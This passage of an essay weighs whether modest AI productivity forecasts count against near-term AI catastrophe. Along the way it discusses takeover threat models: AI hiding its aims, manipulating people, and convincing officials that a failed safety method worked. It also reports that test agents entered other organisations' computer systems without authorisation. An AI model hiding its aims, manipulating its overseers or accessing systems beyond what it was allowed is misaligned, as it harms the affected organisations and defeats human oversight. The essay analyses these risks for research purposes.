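Physical limits are harder to assess. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times today's GDP. If output grew 30 per cent a year, it would reach that level in 13 years. But GDP measures value rather than tonnes, so better medicine or software could add to it without using 30 times as much steel. Energy and land would still become expensive if AI needed much more of both, and those higher prices could slow growth well before the economy reached any absolute limit.

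Local political opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Research also gets harder as it advances. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that industries from farming to semiconductors needed ever more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. AI could supply that effort, but to speed up growth it would have to add effort faster than new ideas become harder to find.

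### Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti put many of these forces into one model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates. But they set the elasticity of substitution at 0.3, so scarce tasks hold back output even more than in Acemoglu's model.

Jones and Tonetti base their figures for the future on the past. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several US industries and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. For private business as a whole, the estimated share of tasks done by machines rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They then calculated how fast machines must have improved to account for the official productivity figures. In private business, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks.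 In the computer industry, the gap was at least 9.5 points. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

They use one gap for a future in which AI continues the historical pattern of private business, and the other for a future in which AI makes machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

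| | AI continues the historical pattern | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

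Infinite income is impossible, so a prediction of it means that growth has become too fast for the model to apply. The start of the fast scenario is already wrong, because it has the economy growing by 4.2 per cent a year in 2020, whereas US output per hour has grown by only 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019. The scenario is more useful as an estimate of how long an explosion would take once machines everywhere began improving that quickly, which is still almost 40 years.

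Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly automation and ideas reinforce each other. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number they call Φ (phi). With their figures, it is roughly

Φ = ⅓ × (0.5 + 0.57 × θ)

where θ (theta) is the percentage by which machines improve when the stock of ideas grows by 1 per cent. The ⅓ reflects the growing difficulty of research: raising the stock of ideas by 1 per cent takes about 3 per cent more research spending. The 0.5 is the improvement in people's own work, and the 0.57 depends on capital's share of income. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, growth explodes. The historical pattern gives a θ of 4.13 and a Φ of 0.95, while the computer industry gives a θ of 9.96 and a Φ of 2.06.

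The historical scenario is therefore very close to the dividing line. Its growth rate eventually settles at 19 per cent a year, but only after a very long transition. Jones and Tonetti's main scenario was on the explosive side of the line in their January draft and on the other side by March. This revision reversed the long-run conclusion, but it changed the predicted gain in income by 2060 only from 19 to 13 per cent.

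They also compare three endings to the historical scenario. In one, machines eventually take over every task and growth explodes. In another, 3 per cent of tasks always need people, and growth falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the third, which lies between these extremes, the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so we can't tell from a modest ten-year forecast whether growth will eventually explode or nearly stop.

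The work's weakest part is its reliance on ChatGPT. If machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate, their minimum lead over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The scenarios also don't include a date when AI can do most human work. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, cites a fast scenario with 13 per cent growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then, because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to weak links. Both disputes concern how long people will remain necessary. Past automation can't settle that question, because AI may not resemble earlier machines.

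### Can AI research speed itself up?

AI companies already use AI to improve AI, and this loop could become strong long before machines do all the work in the economy. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper dated 15 September, tried to measure its strength. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, without more researchers or more computing power. In their model, it can if

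return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on capability > 1

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests of AI. On that scale, the effect of better algorithms is about 6.5, so tripling their efficiency adds about 7 points. The remaining number is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point of capability, and it must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

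The best available estimate is a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made programmers more productive. Staff at Anthropic later reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain.

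Even 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gains, and faster work by researchers speeds up research only partly, since experiments also need chips. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and they believe the effect is growing. Among other signs, they cite OpenAI's July report that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself but could in the near future. In a July note, METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

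An acceleration could also stop early. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short bursts of progress because AI is better at some parts of research than others. Shortages of data, or of computing power for experiments, could have the same effect.

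They also separate narrow from broad capabilities. AI might rapidly become better at writing code and improving algorithms, where answers are easy to check, but improve much more slowly at the varied tasks that make up most of the economy. AI research could then accelerate sharply while GDP growth stayed ordinary. If the broader capabilities followed later, economic forecasts made in the meantime would have been of little use as a warning.

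### How far the forecasts count against a near boom

Acemoglu's forecast would be strong evidence against a boom by 2034 if other evidence showed that AI will take on only about 5 per cent of work by then. There is some evidence of this for the next year or two, since most US firms still don't use AI and a large increase in code has led to a much smaller increase in finished software. The evidence for the early 2030s is much thinner, because people disagree about what AI will be able to do by then. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues put the chance that AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 at 14 per cent on average. Acemoglu's forecast assumes this won't happen, so it gives them no reason to lower that figure.

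Weak links are better evidence against a near-term boom, because they would slow growth even if AI became highly capable. Suppose AI made a third of all tasks free within ten years and every displaced worker moved to the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, the simple formula implies that output would rise by about 79 per cent, or 6 per cent a year. That is far more than Acemoglu expects but only a fifth of the explosive rate. Explosive growth within a decade would require AI to take over most physical work too, or to improve the remaining work very quickly through research.

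But relying on weak links undermines the argument from modest forecasts, just as the survey's answers did, because weak links can keep growth low even if AI is very capable. For example, the essay by the Foundation for American Innovation expresses doubt that growth can become explosive but predicts an "intelligence explosion" that will speed up science and technology. A critic who rejects the boom because of weak links therefore has to give up step 2 of the argument, and with it the inference that near-general AI is not close.

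## Does a small effect on output mean a small risk of catastrophe?

Showing that no boom is coming would refute the doom story only if step 4 of the argument from modest forecasts is true, meaning that only boom-level AI could kill very many people or take control from humanity. A technology has to spread widely before it changes national output much. Some catastrophes would also require AI to spread widely, but others would require only that someone misuse a single system.

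### Attacks, accidents and force

An attacker who wants to start an epidemic or shut down a power grid needs one capable AI system and some skill of his own. It makes no difference to him whether accountants and call centres have adopted AI.

Researchers have measured some of the help he might get. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 leading systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found that with AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

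Causing an epidemic would take much more than that. The ratio doesn't show how often either group succeeded, and an attacker would still need materials, laboratory skill and a sufficiently dangerous virus. But none of this requires economic growth. If AI helped a few hundred attackers overcome all these obstacles, national output would look the same until an attack.

Loss of control over a few very capable systems is harder to judge. In this scenario an AI pursues aims that its makers did not intend, perhaps after hiding them for a while, and people fail to stop it. The system could be in a laboratory and have no customers. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, argue that it would still need us. People supply AI with its electricity, chips and network cables, so a superintelligent system would have as much reason to preserve humanity as we have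 to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without people only after machines had taken over mining, shipping, chip-making, power stations and the building of data centres. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and each major step towards full automation would give people a chance to intervene.

If Richards and colleagues are right, slow growth is a reason to think extinction by rogue AI is far off. But their argument covers only an AI that wants to survive and understands what it depends on. The doom story also includes permanent loss of control, and an AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them in charge. Richards and colleagues consider the possibility that AI could manipulate people into building what it needs, and they recommend better AI literacy and tools like those that combat phishing. That seems a weak defence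 against an AI assumed to outperform people at almost any cognitive task.

Richards and colleagues directly contradict step 4 on military use. They write that an AI connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions by behaving unexpectedly, and that such accidents are more likely with flawed systems than with superintelligent ones. In this case, a less capable system can be more dangerous. Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare* says that AI in the military "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) already increases the speed and scale of attacks, but it is a campaign statement and doesn't measure by how much.

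Productivity figures are a poor measure of that effect anyway. The main US series covers only nonfarm businesses, so it excludes the armed forces, and national accounts generally value government services at cost. If an army became twice as deadly on the same budget, measured output would not rise.

Power can become concentrated through force or wealth. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI surveillance and autonomous military units could remove this check and let a state detect and stop unrest before it grew. Most countries spend only a few per cent of GDP on their armed forces and police, so a government could automate much of that work without a visible effect on growth.

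The route through wealth depends more on the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to what happens in states that live on oil revenue, which need less tax from their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. AI profits could replace taxes in this way only if AI produced a large share of national income. A single company, like Acemoglu's imaginary Corporation X, could become dominant even if AI produced less than that, because it can take sales from its rivals while total output barely changes.

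### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about a slower process that involves no plotting AI or robot army. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because these systems need people in order to work. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US GDP for over a century, and consumers, most of whom live on wages, account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a harmful ideology needs enough surviving followers to spread it.

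AI could remove that need in the following way:

1. Firms replace workers with cheaper AI, and firms that refuse lose business to those that don't.
2. Wages shrink as a share of income, so ordinary people have less influence over what the economy produces.
3. Governments live increasingly on taxes from AI profits, and have less reason to educate their citizens or consult them.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion in favour of further replacement.

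People could try to stop this by having the state share out the profits, but they would then depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but lose the ability to decide what happens. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy is rich. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in extinction and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

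The process depends on AI replacing people nearly everywhere. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the same sequence, in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Slow adoption stops this sequence before AI is widely used. If AI takes over only about 5 per cent of work by 2034, as Acemoglu expects, nearly everyone who works today will still earn wages and pay taxes then.

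This is a serious problem for some forecasts of doom. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, with four fifths of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. He expects this to happen through the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people. Anyone who accepts Acemoglu's forecast should think this outcome very unlikely between 2030 and 2035, and less likely between 2035 and 2040 than Critch does.

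The forecast doesn't rule out the same process later in the century. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped, most jobs would be safe for good. But a forecast that is low because firms adopt AI slowly gives no reason to expect progress to stop.

Output would also be a poor warning sign, because in relative disempowerment fast growth hides people's loss of influence. Rising wages would not prove safety either. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before automation is complete. They suggest tracking labour's share of income, the share of GDP that AI produces, and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Labour's share is already at a record low in the United States, but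 it began to fall long before chatbots.

Parts of the process could happen before AI has a large effect on the economy. Politicians can let AI draft their laws, and millions of people can take advice and affection from AI companions, without much change in GDP. These habits might weaken people's control over politics and culture. But as long as people still earn the wages and staff the army, they keep the means to reverse that loss of control.

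| Route | What it needs | Must large productivity gains come first? | Weight of low growth as evidence against it soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or cyber attack | One capable system and one bad actor | No | Almost none |
| Loss of control over a few systems | Very capable AI that people fail to contain | Not to take control, but probably to survive without people | Weak against takeover, stronger against deliberate extinction |
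| Military use | Armed forces that rely on AI, which may be flawed | No | Almost none |
| Concentration of power | Automated surveillance and force, or a very large income from AI | Not by force; usually through wealth | Weak against force, moderate against wealth |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replacing people across the economy, the state and culture | Yes, or at least very wide replacement of workers | Strong |

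### Small inputs and large losses

The weak links that would slow a boom also make an economy fragile. If abundant software can't make up for a shortage of electricity, an attack on the electricity supply does damage out of proportion to what people spend on electricity.

The formula from the discussion of explosive growth, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, gives a sense of the scale. Take an input that makes up 5 per cent of the economy, and suppose that 90 per cent of it disappears while everything else stays where it is. The remaining tenth counts in the average as 1/0.1, or 10, so

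Y = 1 ÷ (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10) = 1 ÷ 1.45 = 0.69

In this example, losing 90 per cent of an input that makes up a twentieth of the economy cuts output by about 31 per cent. A proportional estimate, 0.90 × 0.05, would put the loss at 4.5 per cent. Ten times as much of the same input would raise output by only 4.7 per cent. AI could therefore do little for growth in some part of the economy and still do enormous harm there.

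No real input matches this illustration. If workers could move to make up part of the shortfall, the loss would be about 19 per cent. A 31 per cent fall that lasted one month would take less than 3 per cent off the year's output. A fall that lasted a year would be a disaster on the scale of the Great Depression, but still much less severe than the catastrophe in the doom story. The calculation also assumes that somebody can destroy 90 per cent of the input, which depends on how good the attackers and defenders are.

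### The shared-capability defence

Step 4 can be defended better than the table suggests. A system that could outwit the world's armies, police forces and security engineers would have to be superb at planning, programming, science and persuasion, all of which employers pay well for. A company that owned such a system would have good reason to sell its work, and would easily find customers. So if nobody can find that economic value, the capability probably doesn't exist either.

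A reader made this point in a comment on *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact*, a 2024 essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel in The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel had argued that AI brought a long-run danger without any visible benefit, since creating a species at least as intelligent as ourselves is risky whatever happens to GDP. The reader could not imagine AI posing a high chance of doom without also being very good at, for example, coding.

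This is a sound kind of inference, and its strength depends on how quickly value would follow capability. Let p be the chance someone gives, before looking at the statistics, that systems this dangerous exist. Let a be the chance of seeing ordinary productivity figures if they do, and b the chance if they don't. After seeing ordinary figures, the chance should be

(p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

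In this invented example, p is 10 per cent and b is 95 per cent. If such systems would probably have shown up in the figures by now, so that a is only 20 per cent, the chance falls from 10 to about 2 per cent. If businesses would still be working out how to use them, so that a is 80 per cent, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent.

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues raised their growth forecast for the late 2020s by less than a percentage point when they assumed rapid AI progress. A few years of national data could easily miss a difference of that size, which is some reason to think that *a* is high.

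The defence also fits some dangers better than others. Paid work has to be reliable, because a customer must check everything if one answer in ten is wrong. An attacker can fail several times and still do harm. A system that succeeds three times in ten would be useless for running a payroll, but in ten independent attempts it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰), provided nobody notices the failures and fixes the weakness. The absence of large economic gains is therefore decent evidence that AI can't yet overpower humanity, which would require sustained competence at many things. It is much weaker evidence that AI can't help someone carry out a single devastating attack.

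A researcher who wants to know whether AI is very good at coding can test that directly, without waiting for an effect to show up in the national accounts. By 2026 the sign that Hoel's reader had looked for was largely there. AI was writing a great deal of working code, and its effect on aggregate productivity was still unclear.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different reason to doubt that catastrophe is near. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They divide the path from invention to effect into stages: researchers find new capabilities, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan's World Bank slides of the same title describe speed limits at every stage, safety among them,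 and effects that take decades to unfold.

They argue, in part, that people adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do the most harm. In a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they discuss a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI. Much of that use was mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Malpractice law, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices all discourage doctors from handing decisions over to AI.

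Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more human work to consist of directing AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). On this view, a very capable system is dangerous only once somebody gives it the means to act. The guide states more generally that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, rather than when it is developed. That leaves time to strengthen computer security, public health and other defences, an approach Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience.

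This looks like the missing support for step 4, but its authors don't use it that way. The guide explains that their economic and safety arguments are largely different, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. The economic argument is that better models won't remove the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can keep AI under control even if its aims are wrong, and that this doesn't look especially hard. After the journalist Derek Thompson took up their work in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* repeated the distinction, saying that many readers, Thompson among them, find the framework useful for the economy but remain unconvinced about safety. In the framework, expectations for jobs depend on slow diffusion, and confidence about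 misuse depends on resilience.

In the same reply they argue that governments can invest heavily in resilience now or be forced into harsher and less effective measures later, such as trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. They call that approach brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Slow diffusion helps only if society uses the extra time to prepare.

Deployment also differs from diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor make this distinction when arguing against people who think AI is spreading fast. A company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of users almost at once, but the users take years to change how they work. By their own account, though, the risk begins with deployment, which they describe as instantaneous. Slow diffusion protects people only from harms that depend on many users changing their habits, and a malicious early adopter can do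 harm without that change.

Their forecast is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the original essay is meant to describe the median outcome and gives no probabilities. A reader can accept all of it as the most likely course of events and still agree with Evan Hubinger that AI has a one in ten chance of wiping out humanity.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three people who had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate its own research and soon transforms the world. All five thought that in early 2029 the world would probably still look basically as it did in 2025, with people employed to do most things. Yet the three *AI 2027* writers gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything humans can, but faster and more cheaply.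 Both camps predict ordinary economic growth until 2029, so it can't count in favour of either.

The five also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that a rapid rise in capability inside a secretive company could be catastrophic. Such a rise, if kept secret, would not appear in any productivity statistics. They disagree about whether it could happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI needs feedback from the real world to become that capable, though they concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, rejects both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that control without alignment is enough.

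### Cyber capability in 2026

Both defences can be compared with what happened in 2026, when AI became much better at breaking into computers. AISI gives models self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the figure was 16 minutes.

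In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, an almost sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, published in May. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI can't say whether the two models mark a new trend, partly because its tasks are no longer hard enough to measure them properly.

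AISI also runs two longer exercises in which a model attacks a small simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step exercise in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

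Someone who had watched only the productivity figures, which showed no clear AI effect, would have missed the change in cyber capability. This counts against the simple form of the shared-capability defence, which holds that AI with no visible value has no dangerous capability. A narrower version survives, because value and capability did rise together in programming, which is close to hacking. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers who adopted AI finished more software, but the field is too small to move the national figures. A takeover would also require broader competence than skill at breaking into networks.

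During testing in the same months, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' real computer systems without authorisation. The agents were not working for customers at the time, so the slow adoption of AI by hospitals and banks did not protect the affected organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test with access to the outside world is already a kind of deployment, and that better containment would have prevented the harm. That is reasonable, but it means that deployment can begin inside a laboratory long before a product reaches the economy.

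None of these incidents was a catastrophe. They don't show that AI can defeat a well-defended power grid or military network, and they aren't evidence that the agents wanted power. An agent that has learned to complete its task by any available means will sometimes access systems it shouldn't. This fits Acemoglu's complaint about bad training at least as well as it fits the idea of machines turning on their makers. Companies can also learn from these incidents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope.

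The simulated networks in AISI's exercises were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI says its results don't show how well such abilities would work against defended systems in the real world. The lack of defenders makes attacks look easier, but AISI also limits how much text a model may process in the shorter tasks, which makes the models look weaker than they are. Defenders also report significant advances in finding weaknesses before attackers do. AISI is now building harder exercises with active defences, and their results will be much better evidence about the risk of a cyber catastrophe than another year of productivity figures.

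## Would a boom have to come before a catastrophe?

Even if a rogue AI or an attacker needs no help from economic growth, a boom might still provide a warning. AI able to take control from humanity would have weaker predecessors, and companies would have sold the work those systems did. If the predecessors had to cause a boom first, normal economic growth would mean that the danger was still some years away. People who worry about AI disagree about whether the boom has to come first. The best-known dispute is between Paul Christiano, who formerly ran an alignment team at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about superintelligence for over twenty years.

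### Christiano's gradual rise

In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", Christiano predicts a slow takeoff, meaning that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent it takes about 23 years. Even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in world output in history.

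Christiano reasons that a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would be easier to build and would affect the economy and war nearly as much, so investors would make sure somebody built it first. If a company can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have profited by spending half as much on an AI that would transform the world but couldn't take it over.

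If so, economic statistics that show no boom would be reassuring, at least for a few years. Christiano himself used the argument to predict that AI would change the world sooner than his opponents expected.

### Yudkowsky's abrupt end

Yudkowsky worked through the essay passage by passage in September 2021 and then argued with its author. In the transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he says he mainly expects that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

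His most economic reason is that law and institutions hold back the use of new technology. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years. Perfect translation software would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. In his view, only an AI strong enough to bypass governments could overcome these limits, and such an AI would already be deadly. A company with that technology could also build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved it.

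Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build more factories, solar panels, robots and mines. Yudkowsky's account also fits housing and medicine much better than software, which companies can sell without a licence. Yudkowsky granted that a sudden jump in income was most likely in a lightly regulated industry such as coding tools.

Yudkowsky also expects thresholds, and AI that improves AI might cross one similar to the threshold in a nuclear reactor. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 new ones, the chain reaction dies out, shrinking to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after 10,000 generations. With an average of 1.001, it grows to about 22,000 times its original size over the same number of generations.

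How sudden this would look depends on how long each generation lasts. In a reactor, a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If each generation of AI took three months and improved on the last by 0.1 per cent, AI would take more than 170 years to double its abilities. Christiano's reply relies on the same point about speed. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and sees no reason why it would first have to be able to double its abilities in ten seconds.

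Their other disagreement is about precedent. Yudkowsky points out that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies try to make every version useful. Yudkowsky replies that inventions often come from small projects outside the main investment, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did. Christiano thinks such surprises become rare once an industry has spent trillions of dollars looking for improvements.

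Neither man persuaded the other, but the argument from regulation doesn't depend on thresholds or surprises. Even if AI improves as smoothly as Christiano expects, regulation can delay its effect on output.

Simple arithmetic can also delay the signal, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose that AI accounts for 0.2 per cent of world output and quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Total growth over the next five years is then 3.6, 5.3, 12, 34 and 96 per cent. AI grows at a constant rate throughout, yet for the first two years an economist would see little out of the ordinary. (Bottlenecks would probably slow the later years.)

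### Kokotajlo's point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had already attacked the use of output as a measure in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He is concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come long before anyone is hurt. Both it and a boom would be effects of AI's capabilities, each after a delay:

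date of the boom = date AI becomes able to cause it + time for AI to spread

point of no return = date AI becomes able to cause it + time for AI, or its users, to act

In an invented case, AI becomes able to cause a boom in 2030 but takes ten years to spread. It becomes able to seize power only in 2034 but takes one year to do so. The point of no return is then 2035, five years before the boom. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the two dates to coincide has to show that both the capabilities and the delays are similar. He gives several ways in which the point of no return could come first:

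- The important skills might arrive together, so that AI goes quickly from doing everything badly to doing everything well, before the economy can respond.
- Politics and war might be easier for AI than running an economy. To replace millions of workers, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction could afford one brilliant adviser that costs a million dollars a day. Conquest can also be faster than building factories. Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico.
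- An AI with the wrong aims might only have to neutralise its opponents, for example by convincing people in power that a failed safety method had worked.
- A company or government that dismisses the risk might use AI to win the argument against its critics, even if the AI has no aims of its own.
- Rival powers might keep their best AI for themselves instead of selling it.
- AI-driven persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on how to manage AI.
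- A catastrophe might simply be easier to cause than a boom, whether by accident or on purpose.
- Research tools might improve so fast that dangerous inventions exist by the time the first useful ones have spread.

He later added Yudkowsky's point about regulation. He also makes a general argument that doesn't depend on any one scenario. If the important skills arrive together, everything happens too fast for output to serve as a warning, and if they arrive separately, the dangerous ones may come before the ones that raise output.

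Kokotajlo also shows that a takeoff can be slow by Christiano's definition and still give no warning. He imagines a government that requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI costing $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. The takeoff counts as slow because output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, even though people lost control before growth rose. Scott Alexander jokes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that measuring takeoff by GDP will probably work if someone can put a dollar value on whatever AIs make for themselves after wiping out humanity.

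### Objections to Kokotajlo

Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to speed up first. He thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could put them to use in the months or years before much better versions existed. This would shorten the first delay in the formula. Such quick adoption is plausible for software, but much less so for hospitals or power stations, where its speed depends on customers and regulators.

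Kokotajlo's historical precedent is open to question too. He argues that European empires had passed the point of no return for much of the world by 1700, when they controlled most of the Americas and the oceans, while world output took off only with the Industrial Revolution. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay replied that growth was already unusually fast by then. World population was growing by about 0.18 per cent a year, twice the earlier rate, and grew by 0.41 per cent a year from 1700 to 1820. The commenter also recommended looking at individual countries, whose figures are more reliable. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, but thought most of his points survived. The conquest of Mexico, finished by 1521, fits his argument better than anything around 1700.

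One of his reasons is weaker now than it was in 2020, when he could describe the opposition to a misaligned AI as a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An AI would now have many more people to convince, though Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with the call.

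Kokotajlo says that his arguments are not conclusive and that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates. His arguments show only that danger could come before a boom, but this weakens the argument from modest forecasts, because ordinary growth statistics are reassuring only if the boom would nearly always come first.

### AI research inside the laboratories

In 2021 Christiano described a milestone that would not show up in output statistics. At some point, he said, AI will make people and AI together twice as good at advancing AI, even after accounting for all real bottlenecks. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the milestone would fit into a single year. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure such progress.

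Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's own ratings, its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90 per cent of the work, but does none of it fully autonomously. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that no standard method exists for measuring AI's share of the work and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The percentages also don't measure how much faster the work goes.

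METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published their findings on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark scores behind the estimate have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

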